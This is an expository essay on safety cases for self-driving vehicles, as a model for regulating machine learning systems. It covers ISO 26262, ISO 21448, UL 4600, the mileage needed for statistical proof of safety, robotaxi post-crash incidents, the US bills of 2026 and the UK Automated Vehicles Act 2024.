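# Safety cases for self-driving vehicles as a model for regulating machine learning systems

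## Safety cases and the two car standards that came first: ISO 26262 and ISO 21448

A self-driving vehicle carries out the whole task of driving with no person at the controls, using hardware and software that engineers call an automated driving system (ADS). Much of the software is learned. Developers train neural networks on recorded examples to recognise pedestrians, lanes and traffic lights, rather than writing rules for recognising them. Failures of the system can kill, as can failures of aircraft, reactors and railway signals, for which engineers developed the discipline of safety assurance. Two international car standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, brought that discipline to vehicle electronics and then to automated driving. The American standard UL 4600, British legislation and a UN regulation adopted in June 2026 have since built on them. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable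 general-purpose models at a given time, have also taken up one of the main tools of safety assurance, the safety case.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. A very small one, for an imaginary hospital shuttle, might run:

- Claim: the shuttle is acceptably safe to carry passengers around the hospital grounds, by day, at up to 15 mph.
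- Argument: it could seriously hurt someone by hitting a person, by hitting a vehicle, or by braking so hard that a standing passenger falls, and the design reduces each of these risks to a level the hospital has agreed to accept.
- Evidence: the reviewed list of hazards, braking tests on a closed track, simulated crossings, and the logs of six months' running with a supervisor on board.

The claim depends most on the middle line. If the shuttle also reverses out of its bay, and nobody put reversing on the list, the claim fails even if the braking tests are good. The first line also matters because it limits the claim to one place and one speed. A real safety case has hundreds of nested claims like this, and its owners maintain it from the first design work until they scrap the system. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry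 in 1965 in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*.

Safety cases belong with goal-based regulation, in which the authority sets the outcome and leaves the developer to show how the product reaches it. Under prescriptive regulation, the authority itself fixes the design features, tests or limits. US vehicle rules are largely prescriptive. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards as specific tests for specific safety features, most of them aimed at conventional cars. Two inspectors who apply a prescriptive test should quickly get the same answer, but someone has to know beforehand what to test, and nobody has the full list for a learned driver on a public road. Goal-based rules don't require that list, but the regulator must judge an argument, which takes more skill than checking a test result.

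The two ISO standards fall somewhere in between. They are voluntary, and they describe in detail the steps a developer should follow but leave the design open.

### ISO 26262: harm from malfunctions

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which concerns the dangers caused by malfunctions in a car's electrical or electronic systems. It defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and harm means injury to people, not damage to property. A risk is unreasonable when people would judge it unacceptable in its context under "valid societal moral concepts", and the definition sets no numerical threshold.

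The work starts with a hazard analysis and risk assessment. Engineers list the ways a system could malfunction and pair each with a driving situation, and the pair is a hazardous event. Kugler Maag, a consultancy, gives the example of headlights that go out on a winding country road at night. The engineers then grade each event on three scales:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injury) to S3 (injuries that are life-threatening or fatal).
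- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and reflects how often the situation comes up. E4 fits situations that fill more than about a tenth of driving time.
- Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and reflects whether the people involved could still avert the harm. C3 means that fewer than nine in ten drivers would manage it.

Together the grades give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, which sets how rigorously the developer must deal with the hazard. ISO lists the combinations in a table, but the level can also be found by adding the three digits. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower sum requires only ordinary quality management, and an event with a zero on any scale falls outside the scheme.

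For example, the controller of a power-steering motor could fail and swing the wheels hard to one side at motorway speed. The car would leave its lane and hit a barrier or a lorry, so severity is S3. Motorway driving is routine, so exposure is E4. Few drivers could overpower the motor in the half second available, so controllability is C3. These ratings add up to 10, which corresponds to ASIL D. The engineers write a safety goal (the motor must never steer without a command) and assign the D grade to every part that affects that goal. ASIL D sets a target of less than one dangerous random failure in 100 million hours of operation for the electronics, and calls for the most demanding forms of test coverage for the software. Engineers can also split the requirement between two independent elements, each built to a lower grade, provided that no single fault can disable both.

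The headlight failure gets a lower rating. It could plausibly be rated S3 for a crash into a tree, E3 because dark winding roads make up a modest part of most people's driving, and C2 because most drivers would brake and hold their line. These add up to 8, or ASIL B. The rating is one grade lower because drivers are expected to handle the failure, which requires no engineering from the manufacturer.

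Without a driver, that reduction no longer applies. Koopman and Widen call controllability "potentially problematic" for vehicles without a crew. Other road users may still jump clear or swerve, so the scale keeps some meaning, but nobody in the car can act. The automated system's own reaction does not count, because analysts rate hazards before they credit any protection built into the design. Rating controllability at C3 moves the headlight failure from ASIL B to ASIL C, and many hazards of ordinary cars move up in the same way. Analysts can still carry out the procedure, at least for a single, very restricted job. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) reports a completed analysis for a vehicle that guards roadworks on the hard shoulder of a motorway with no human supervision.

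Drivers also decide when not to drive. A developer specifies a system's operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it is meant to work. In older safety engineering, a pilot or driver kept the machine within those conditions. Koopman and Widen point out that a driverless car must do this itself. It must not start a trip into fog it cannot handle, and it needs an acceptably safe response if fog comes down while it is crossing a bridge.

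Learned software causes a different difficulty, because ISO 26262 expects a chain that a reviewer can follow from safety goal to software requirement to code to test. In a steering controller, for example, a requirement caps the motor's torque, a few lines of code enforce the cap, and a test tries to exceed it. A network that finds pedestrians in camera images has no such lines of code. Its developers trained it because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) describes the substitute for a specification as a set of assumptions embedded in the architecture and the training data. A reviewer can check that the computer multiplies the network's weights correctly, but this gives very little evidence about whether the network will detect a child in a raincoat.

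Suppose a self-driving car hits a child because its neural network did not detect the child. The chip is sound, the code has no bugs, and the network correctly computed the function it learned in training. It is hard to say that anything malfunctioned under ISO 26262, because the standard expressly excludes nominal performance, which is how well a system does its job when it works as designed.

### ISO 21448: harm when nothing has broken

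ISO wrote a second standard, ISO 21448, to cover that gap. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also known as SOTIF, keeps the definition of safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and applies it to hazards from functional insufficiencies. These are shortfalls in what a system was specified or able to do that cause harm even though nothing has broken. In its introduction, ISO (2022) notes that ISO 26262 assumes the intended function is safe, and lists machine learning among the techniques for which that assumption needs separate work.

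Such shortfalls come in two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in the developers' requirements, such as an uncommon road sign that they never listed and the car therefore cannot process. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a sensor's range or a classifier's accuracy. Either can have no effect for years until a triggering condition, some particular feature of a scene, activates it. In ISO's example, a car is on a highway when its automatic emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. The circumstances that made the sign look like a vehicle are the triggering condition, the classifier's poor accuracy is the insufficiency, and the needless braking is the hazardous behaviour. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on how closely the next car is following.

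ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep while using a hands-free steering system that needs supervision. It does not cover cyberattacks or deliberate abuse.

The method sorts driving scenarios into four areas, by whether the developers know of them and whether they are hazardous.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: the system copes, and tests confirm it | Area 2: the developers must fix, restrict or show the risk to be acceptable |
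| Unknown | Area 4: harmless surprises | Area 3: dangerous surprises |

Development under SOTIF aims to shrink areas 2 and 3. Testing and analysis move scenarios from area 3 into area 2, and changes to the design, or limits on where the car may drive, then move them into area 1. An accident can also reveal an unknown scenario. Koopman and Widen recount how a robotaxi in San Francisco followed an articulated bus, which has a pivot in the middle. The robotaxi tracked the front half of the bus, ignored the back half although its sensors had detected it, and ran into it. After the crash, the articulated bus was a known scenario that engineers could work on. Area 3 never empties, and no one can count the scenarios that remain in it, so the developer has to argue that the remaining risk is small enough.

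The standard uses two quantities in that argument. The acceptance criterion is the highest tolerable risk, for example one accident in a given distance, taken from traffic statistics. The validation target is the test result that would support a claim to meet that criterion, such as a certain number of hours on the road without hazardous behaviour. The acceptance criterion determines how large the validation target must be.

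### The mileage needed to support a claim by driving alone

Suppose a developer wants to show that its cars kill people no more often than human drivers do, and proposes to show it by driving. Let the human rate be r deaths per mile. If the cars were exactly as dangerous as that, the chance of covering n miles without a death would be (1 − r) multiplied by itself n times, which for a tiny r is very nearly e^(−rn). The developer drives until this chance has dropped to 1 − C, where C is the confidence it wants. A fleet as bad as the benchmark, or worse, would then have at most a 1 − C chance of so clean a record. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives

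miles = −ln(1 − C) / r

A fleet must drive about 3/R miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is below R per mile. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND, 2016) used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and arrived at 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

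Using the current fatality rate hardly changes the answer. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, puts the rate at 1.10 for 2025, the latest full year. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* puts it at 1.02 for January to June 2026, but first-half rates tend to be lower than full-year rates (the first half of 2025 was 1.05), so the full-year 2025 figure is the more reliable one to use.

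| Benchmark for human drivers | Events per 100 million miles | Event-free miles needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, 2013 | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Deaths, 2025 | 1.10 | 272 million |
| Deaths, first half of 2026 | 1.02 | 294 million |
| Reported injuries, 2013 | 77 | 3.9 million |

These figures are lower bounds because they assume no deaths during the test. One death raises the requirement at the 2025 rate to about 431 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet would need 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars, to measure the death rate to within 20% instead of merely bounding it. Injuries, however, are common enough that a few million miles are informative, and a developer can collect that many.

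When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles. Waymo, which grew out of that project, reports 170.7 million miles with no human driver through December 2025, so driving the required distance is no longer unrealistic. But even if there had been no deaths over those miles, they would support the claim at only about 85% confidence. The comparison is also rough, because Waymo compares its crash rates with human benchmarks for surface streets, while the national death rate also includes motorways and motorcycles.

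A worse problem, which more driving does not solve, is that the formula treats every mile as a trial of the same system, while developers change their software all the time. An engineer can often show which functions a change to hand-written code affects. Retraining, however, adjusts weights throughout a network, so an update that improves the handling of buses may degrade the handling of bicycles. Ullrich and colleagues conclude that tuning a pre-trained network for a particular task makes all earlier proofs and validations obsolete. Read strictly, that resets the mileage count to zero with each release, and no company is going to drive 272 million miles between releases. The old miles still count as evidence if the developer can show that the new version is at least as good wherever the old one was good. But that claim needs its own argument and evidence, from simulation, replayed recordings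 and track tests. Mileage therefore cannot replace a safety case, though it can serve as evidence within one.

### Criticism, and the documents for learned components

Koopman and Widen object to two assumptions in SOTIF: that developers can write a complete enough specification before deployment, and that losses will mostly be crashes. Experience in San Francisco counts against the second. The city's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis obstructing its work, often by stopping where they were when they could not handle a situation. Nobody could show definitively that any of these incidents had harmed a person, and stopping was, in a sense, the safe thing to do, but it put people waiting for the fire engine at risk.

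Another weakness is that the method rests on a narrow set of examples. Those in ISO 21448 come mainly from driver assistance and parking: emergency braking, the gap kept by cruise control, lane keeping and automated valet parking. Work under ISO 26262 is similarly narrow. NHTSA, for example, applied the early phase of that standard to automated lane centering. Ullrich and colleagues found that AI safety research in general has mostly dealt with simple systems, whereas developers now chain several large networks together or train one to do the whole job from camera to steering. A busy junction, with a dozen road users and several weak triggers at once, is much harder to analyse this way than a phantom braking event caused by a misread sign. Single-function examples give little reason to be confident that the method would work in such complex cases.

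Two newer documents partly address this problem. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers the AI elements inside a vehicle, including the trained model. It deals with their wrong outputs as well as their software errors and hardware faults, so it covers the subjects of both older standards. It also describes the properties of an AI system that a developer can use to argue that there is no unreasonable risk. The abstract of the draft mentions the quality and completeness of data, architectural measures to contain failures, and the evidence an assurance argument needs. The developer must therefore justify the training data, which is the nearest available substitute for the missing specification. The document does not cover the details of particular methods, and the example it gives is deep neural networks, which the cars use.

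ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, covers the whole automated driving system. According to *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*, from the British standards body BSI, it gives guidance on design, verification and validation, and what to do after deployment. It applies to Level 3 systems, which may hand control back to a person, and Level 4 systems, which handle their own failures within a limited ODD. It exempts systems that were in operation or under development before it came out, including the robotaxi fleets already carrying passengers by then.

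As of December 2026, the current editions are ISO 26262:2018, ISO 21448:2022, ISO/PAS 8800:2024 and ISO/TS 5083:2025, and ISO has marked the first three for revision. Work on a new ISO 21448 began in October 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, the project page of the German standards body DIN. The replacement for ISO 26262 is further along. On 14 October 2026, a twelve-week ballot opened on the draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, which covers supporting processes such as change management. Kugler Maag's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* forecasts that the new edition will be published in 2027, with software requirements adapted to machine learning and guidelines for handling training data.

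## UL 4600: a standard for judging the safety argument

A company that follows ISO 26262 for malfunctions and ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies still has to show from the results that the vehicle as a whole is safe. UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, sets out what that argument has to cover. Its primary author is Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University. Underwriters Laboratories (2020), the non-profit body behind the UL standards, published the first edition on 1 April 2020, after a vote by a panel from carmakers, insurers, government agencies, universities, a consumer group, and the trucking, robotics and aviation industries.

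At the time, developers had not settled on one technology or one way of testing it, so a list of compulsory sensors or track tests would soon have been out of date. Koopman explained in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* that "we're standardizing the safety case" rather than the product. He compared UL 4600 with a standard that helps makers of infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a patient's vein, avoid overlooking a hazard.

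The second edition came out on 15 March 2022. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Second Edition of UL 4600 Published*, the panel revised the requirements for the safety case, hazard logs, sensors, object tracking, and getting in and out of the vehicle safely. The panel had also started a separate standard for trucks, but dropped it after members decided that trucks and cars did not differ enough to need one. Instead, the third edition added trucking examples to the main text, as UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced in March 2023. The catalogue entry for UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) lists that edition as the most recent, and no fourth seems to have appeared by December 2026. Updates have been slower than planned, since Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*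 (2021) expected one every year or two.

### From a prompt to a piece of evidence

UL 4600 consists largely of lists. Each clause states something the safety case must argue, then lists prompts, which are topics to address, examples, and pitfalls known from earlier projects. Each prompt has one of four grades.

| Grade | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Mandatory | Deal with it in every safety case |
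| Required | Deal with it, unless it cannot apply to this vehicle, and record why |
| Highly recommended | Deal with it, or record a reason for leaving it out |
| Recommended | Consider it; leaving it out needs no recorded reason |

A company whose delivery robot carries only parcels, for instance, can drop the "required" prompts about passengers and record that the robot carries none. A company may also be able to address a prompt without building anything, by documenting why the risk is negligible.

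For machine-learned software, the standard's topics include the quality of training data, the accuracy of its labels and the management of datasets, according to ai-vnv's *UL 4600*, a guide that accompanies a software tool. Suppose a robotaxi company works through these topics for the neural network that finds pedestrians. The company and its figures are imaginary.

1. **Prompt.** The safety case must deal with how well the training data covers the people the cars will meet, including people of kinds the cars will seldom meet.
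2. **Claim.** The company writes that its data represents the pedestrians in its service area, including children, wheelchair users and road workers in high-visibility clothing.
3. **Argument.** The claim holds if the list of groups is complete, the data contains enough of each group, the labels are right, and the engineers test on images that the network never saw in training.
4. **Evidence.** Engineers compare the list of groups with the city's injury records. They count 2 million labelled pedestrians, 800 of them in wheelchairs. A second team relabels 5,000 images and finds 20 people whom the first team missed. On unseen images, the network detects 99.6% of all pedestrians at 30 metres, but only 96% of wheelchair users.

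The last figure undermines the claim. Wheelchair users make up one in 2,500 labels, so the overall average would have hidden the problem. The engineers found it only because the claim specifically covered this group. They can now collect more recordings, slow the cars down, or show that the cars still detect wheelchair users early enough to stop.

A reviewer using UL 4600 follows a chain from claim to data to measured result, instead of the chain from requirement to code to test that ISO 26262 expects. This is a gain, but the chain is looser because UL 4600 doesn't specify, for example, how many wheelchair users the data must include.

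### Safety performance indicators

A developer who writes a safety case before launch must make assumptions about the road, and some of them will be wrong. UL 4600 therefore requires measurements from vehicles in service. A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a measurement tied to a claim in the safety case, with a threshold that shows when the claim has become doubtful. For example, crashes per million miles becomes an SPI only when someone links it to a claim and sets a threshold.

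The imaginary robotaxi company might use an SPI like this:

1. **The claim.** The cars detect a pedestrian late no more than once in 10,000 encounters, where "late" means less than two seconds before the car would reach the person. Before launch, engineers found 4 late detections in 100,000 recorded encounters, which supports the claim with 95% confidence.
2. **The threshold.** The fleet meets 50,000 pedestrians a month. If it only just satisfied the claim, it would average five late detections a month, but chance would push some months higher. The probability of 10 or more is about 3%. The company sets the threshold at 10 and accepts that such a fleet would raise a false alarm about once every two and a half years.
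3. **The breach.** In November the fleet records 14 late detections. If the claim were true, a month that bad would come up less than once in a thousand months. Nobody has suffered an injury.
4. **The diagnosis.** Eleven of the 14 happened in rain after dark, in about 2,000 encounters, which is a rate of one in 180. The other three came from 48,000 encounters, or one in 16,000, well within the claim. Engineers look back at the recordings from before launch and find hardly any rainy nights.
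5. **The revision.** The company stops running in rain after dark and narrows both the operational design domain and the claim to match. To restore the service, it has to support the claim for rainy nights separately. The formula for event-free miles works for encounters too: 3 × 10,000 gives 30,000 rainy-night encounters without a late detection. The fleet used to meet 2,000 a month, so supervised driving at that rate would take 15 months, and the company will want track tests and simulation as well.

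The company has discovered a false claim without waiting for an injury, which is the method's main attraction. Its weak point is the counting, because a car cannot log a pedestrian it failed to detect. The company must find these misses another way, perhaps by running a slower, more accurate program over the recordings or paying people to check a sample. A company could also choose a threshold so loose that no monthly result ever crosses it.

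### What conformance leaves open

When Underwriters Laboratories published UL 4600, it stated that the standard defines no pass/fail criteria for safety and does not cover acceptable levels of risk or road testing. So two companies could both conform even if one aims to be as safe as the average human driver and the other aims to be ten times safer.

The independent assessor's role is also limited. Koopman explains that a developer must have an assessor, but that the assessor can come from inside the company and mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. Experts on the development team judge its technical substance. In the wheelchair example, the assessor would confirm that test results back the claim, and the team's experts would decide whether 96% was good enough. The company doesn't have to show the safety case to the public or to any third party. The assessment report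 covers how far the company met UL 4600's requirements, but not the contents of the safety case.

Koopman defends the flexibility mainly because the technology changes quickly. A standard that fixed the design would have locked in the methods of 2020. A developer working from prompts can skip those that do not apply and add concerns specific to its own vehicle. Keeping safety cases private probably also made the standard easier to adopt, since a detailed safety case contains much of what a company most wants to keep from its competitors.

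These are good reasons if the aim is to help a company find its own mistakes, but a regulator needs a test that gives the same answer whether the agency or the manufacturer runs it. For that reason, American law requires federal vehicle safety standards to be "stated in objective terms". In May 2025 Koopman proposed in his newsletter, *Autonomous System Safety*, adapting UL 4600 into a regulatory standard by making it "objective and repeatable". Some of it should convert easily, because two inspectors will usually agree on whether a company dealt with a mandatory prompt, tracks an indicator for each major claim, and acted when an indicator crossed its threshold. They may well disagree about whether the argument is convincing, which is the most important part. An objective version would tend to test for what inspectors can agree on, and companies could then fill in the lists without much thought.

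Koopman also thinks the usual definition of safety is too narrow. He and William Widen, a law professor, argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that a driverless vehicle must satisfy legal and ethical constraints as well as reduce the risk from each identified hazard. On this view, a fleet could injure fewer people than human drivers and still be unsafe, for example because it runs red lights at empty junctions or hits wheelchair users more often than human drivers do.

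The wording of the ISO definition, "absence of unreasonable risk", may already cover both of these, since most people would call them unreasonable. But engineers apply the definition by combining the probability of an injury with its severity, and that calculation gives almost no weight to running a red light at an empty junction. Koopman and Widen's argument is therefore stronger, although someone still has to decide which constraints belong on the list in their definition. UL 4600 does not settle that either, since its first edition expressly excluded the ethical aspects of a product's behaviour.

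### Robotaxis that kept moving after a collision

UL 4600 is voluntary in the United States. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Vehicles* reports that manufacturers and taxi companies have used it to build safety cases. How robotaxis behave after a collision gives some idea of how well voluntary, private safety cases work.

The best-known example involved Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Bauranov's *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* (2026) recounts how a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian on 2 October 2023 and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but ran her over. Its software did not detect her under the car, which then dragged her 20 feet while pulling over. FreightWaves' *Why Robotaxis Keep Failing While AV Trucks Take the Slow Road* summarises an analysis by Carnegie Mellon researchers, who found that the car had also missed chances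 to avoid hitting her because its software did not recognise that a pedestrian in the next lane was about to be struck. Cruise then submitted a crash report that omitted the dragging. It lost its operating permit, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors closed the company in December 2024. By then, according to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026), Cruise had faced a settlement of roughly $10 million with the victim and a fine from California regulators.

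Pulling over after a crash is usually a sensible safety measure, because a stationary car in a traffic lane is dangerous. But an argument that it is safe depends on the claim that nobody is under or against the car when it moves off, and on evidence that the sensors can detect anyone who is. A reviewer working through a good list of prompts should notice if that claim is missing.

Other companies had similar failures afterwards. Bauranov describes a Waymo car that hit a metal barrier eight months later, tried to pull over, and pushed the barrier along five parked vehicles. In May 2025 Koopman wrote about a Zoox robotaxi that moved after colliding with an e-scooter rider. Using NHTSA's incident database, Bauranov finds that in the two years after the Cruise crash robotaxis kept moving after hitting cyclists, pedestrians and pets. He gives no counts, so we know the failure recurs but not how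 often. But it doesn't happen every time. The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, describes a Waymo car that hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026 and stopped almost immediately. A remote assistant called the emergency services before directing the car to the kerb.

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* shows that the overall crash record is also better than these incidents suggest. Deaths are weaker evidence because there have been so few. Bauranov reports two in 200 million Waymo miles as of February 2026, which is slightly below the American average per mile, but the true rate could plausibly be three times as high.

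There isn't enough evidence to conclude that safety cases don't work. Outsiders can't read these companies' internal arguments, so they can't tell whether Cruise's engineers overlooked the possibility of a trapped pedestrian, relied on poor evidence, or raised the problem and were overruled. There is also no comparison group of similar fleets without safety cases.

The incidents do count against leaving everything to the company. An assessor employed by the company offers little protection when the company is willing to leave the worst part of a crash out of its report. Naming a hazard in a voluntary standard also doesn't eliminate it. The UL panel revised its requirements on leaving the vehicle in 2022, yet Bauranov reports that robotaxi passengers have repeatedly opened doors into oncoming traffic. He also reports that Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses more than 20 times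 in one school year. Under Koopman and Widen's definition, such a pattern would be a safety failure even if no child was hurt.

Secrecy explains only part of this. The whole industry knew about the Cruise dragging within weeks, and any company with a well-kept safety case should have reopened its own argument about vehicles moving after a crash, but no rule required it to. Bauranov's remedy comes from aviation, where the regulator can describe an unsafe condition and require every operator to show by a deadline that it has dealt with the condition. A similar rule would fit easily with safety cases, because after each serious failure at one company, every company would have to re-examine its own.

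### The American bills of 2026

Two bills in Congress would legally require safety cases. One of them, Representative Bob Latta's SELF DRIVE Act, covers automated vehicles generally. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the bill would add a section on vehicles at Level 3 and above to the federal vehicle safety act.

Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objects in Smart Cities Dive (2026) that companies would not routinely have to submit their safety cases to NHTSA. The agency would then tend to read a safety case only after something had gone wrong, when it is least useful. This is a strong objection, but compulsory submission would not be enough unless NHTSA had staff who could judge the safety cases, and Bauranov notes that the agency lost a quarter of its staff in 2025.

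The BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion transport bill, includes a part on automated commercial vehicles. According to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026), the Department of Transportation would have two years to write a performance-based standard. The standard would require manufacturers to show, through a documented safety case, that a vehicle performs at least as safely as a human-driven one. It would apply to vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more and to those that carry many passengers or hazardous materials. Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* points out that this leaves out most robotaxis.

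Unlike UL 4600, the bill sets a level of safety. Manufacturers who tried to demonstrate it through test driving alone would need to drive an impractical number of miles, as Kalra and Paddock described. UL Standards & Engagement offers UL 4600 as a way to build the required argument. The Trucker reports wide criticism that the safety case would let manufacturers certify themselves. American carmakers already do that for conventional safety features, but NHTSA can check those by buying a car and repeating the crash test, and it has no equally simple way to check an argument.

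Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. SELF DRIVE cleared a House subcommittee in February by 12 votes to 11, after its Democratic co-sponsor, Debbie Dingell, withdrew her support. By June the full Energy and Commerce Committee had not reached bipartisan agreement on it. BUILD America 250 passed the House transport committee by 62 to 2 on 22 May, but the full House had not passed it, despite the title of Peters and colleagues' article. In November, Davis (2026) wrote in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* that the full House had never debated or voted on the bill and was unlikely to before the new Congress in January, when unpassed bills lapse. Existing transport programmes run until 11 December under an extension, according to Obando (2026) in *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11*. Rick Larsen, the Democrat due to take over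 the transport committee, wants to start the next round of negotiations from the BUILD text, which could revive its safety-case requirement. The administration is meanwhile working on separate requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, as Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July.

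## The UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 and its statement of safety principles

UL 4600 leaves the company to decide how safe its vehicles must be and whether anyone outside gets to check. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives both decisions to the Secretary of State for Transport, who will judge whether a vehicle can drive itself and can withdraw permission later. The Act became law in May 2024, but two years later its main scheme, in Part 1, had still not come into force because ministers first have to make detailed regulations. In its June 2025 *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*, the Department for Transport aimed to have those regulations by the second half of 2027.

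To see how the scheme would work, take an imaginary company that wants to run robotaxis in Leeds with nobody at the wheel.

### Type approval and the UN regulation

The company's car would first need type approval, the technical assessment that any new model must pass before it goes on the market. The Department for Transport's *Written statement to Parliament* (2025) links this step closely to the UN's work on automated driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the UN forum for vehicle rules approved the results of that work in June 2026, with support from Britain, the EU, Japan, China, Canada and the United States.

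The forum approved two texts with a shared technical core. They differ in legal force, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The UN Regulation, under a 1958 treaty, binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. The global technical regulation, under a 1998 treaty, is a template for countries such as the United States and China, which decide for themselves whether to put it into national law. A country that cannot do so must tell the UN why, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

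Britain will use the UN Regulation, which is not yet in force. The treaty's members have six months from 30 July 2026 to object (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than a fifth of them do, the rules will take effect at the end of January 2027 as Regulation No. 185. UN News had expected them to take effect in about a month.

A manufacturer will then have four main duties:

- Run a safety management system, meaning audited processes for finding, reducing and monitoring risk over the product's life.
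- Write a safety case showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.
- Test the system in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that the tests are credible. A simulated cyclist, for instance, is useful evidence only if the car's sensors would pick up a real one about as well.
- Monitor the vehicles in service, record safety data on board, and report significant incidents to the authorities.

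Much of this resembles UL 4600. The main difference is that a government authority reviews the safety case before approving the car. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative told a UN session in March 2026 that the drafts rely on these processes and documents more than on strict pass/fail tests.

Officials in two countries may still judge the same argument differently. Because each country accepts the others' approvals, a manufacturer could take a weak safety case to the most lenient authority. UN experts are writing guidance to make decisions more consistent, and according to GlobalAutoRegs they were still revising it in September 2026. Britain has some further protection, because type approval alone will not allow a car to drive itself there.

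### The self-driving test and the responsible company

For that, the Leeds company needs an authorisation under section 3 of the Act, which the Secretary of State can grant only if the car satisfies the self-driving test in section 1. The car must be designed or adapted to travel autonomously, and must be able to do so safely and legally. It travels autonomously if equipment controls it and nobody is watching the road ready to step in. Section 1 defines "safely" as "to an acceptably safe standard" and "legally" as with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction.

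The car has to pass only for particular locations and circumstances. Section 4 requires the authorisation to list these, and the list is in effect an operational design domain with legal force. The Leeds cars might pass for the city centre in dry weather but fail for moorland roads in snow.

"Acceptably safe", for a stated use in a stated place, is almost exactly the top-level claim of a safety case, but Part 1 of the Act never mentions safety cases. In Britain they enter mainly through type approval, while the self-driving test and the statement of safety principles set the goal. Ministers could also demand a safety case at authorisation under their section 5 power to set requirements. Most respondents to a 2025 question on this wanted the authority to receive a detailed safety case, according to the department's summary of responses, *Automated vehicles* (2026). Others objected that the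 approach relied too heavily on manufacturers' safety cases without enough independent scrutiny.

Section 6 requires every authorised vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the test. The entity must be of good repute, financially sound and competent. Its responsibility continues after each software update, so the Leeds company could not rely on the original approval if a retrained network had become worse at detecting cyclists. Under section 12, ministers can also require a licensed operator to detect and respond to problems during journeys when nobody on board is in charge.

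### Monitoring, sanctions and false information

Once the robotaxis are in service, section 38 of the Act requires the Secretary of State to monitor how authorised vehicles perform and to publish a report each year. Section 39 also requires the Secretary of State to identify incidents that may call for enforcement and to investigate their causes. Under section 40, ministers can require the police and local authorities to report incidents, so the regulator does not have to depend on the company's account.

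If one of the Leeds cars runs a red light, that single infraction gives the Secretary of State grounds under section 8 to change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The Secretary of State can also suspend it on suspicion alone during an enquiry. An infraction is anything that would be an offence if a person were driving, so running a red light at an empty junction counts, as Koopman and Widen would want. Sections 34 to 36 provide milder sanctions: orders to fix the problem, orders to compensate road users, and financial penalties. Ministers have yet to set the maximum financial penalty.

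The heaviest penalties are for misleading the regulator.

| Section | Offence | Longest prison sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Failing to comply with an official demand for information or an interview, or answering it falsely | 2 years |
| 24 | Giving false or misleading safety information, or withholding safety information that the rules require | 5 years |
| 25 | Committing a section 24 offence that hides a heightened risk, where an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone | 14 years |

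Because a company cannot be imprisoned, sections 26 and 27 extend the first two offences to individuals. The person the company nominated as responsible for the information is liable unless they took all reasonable precautions, and a senior manager is liable if they consented to the offence or connived in it.

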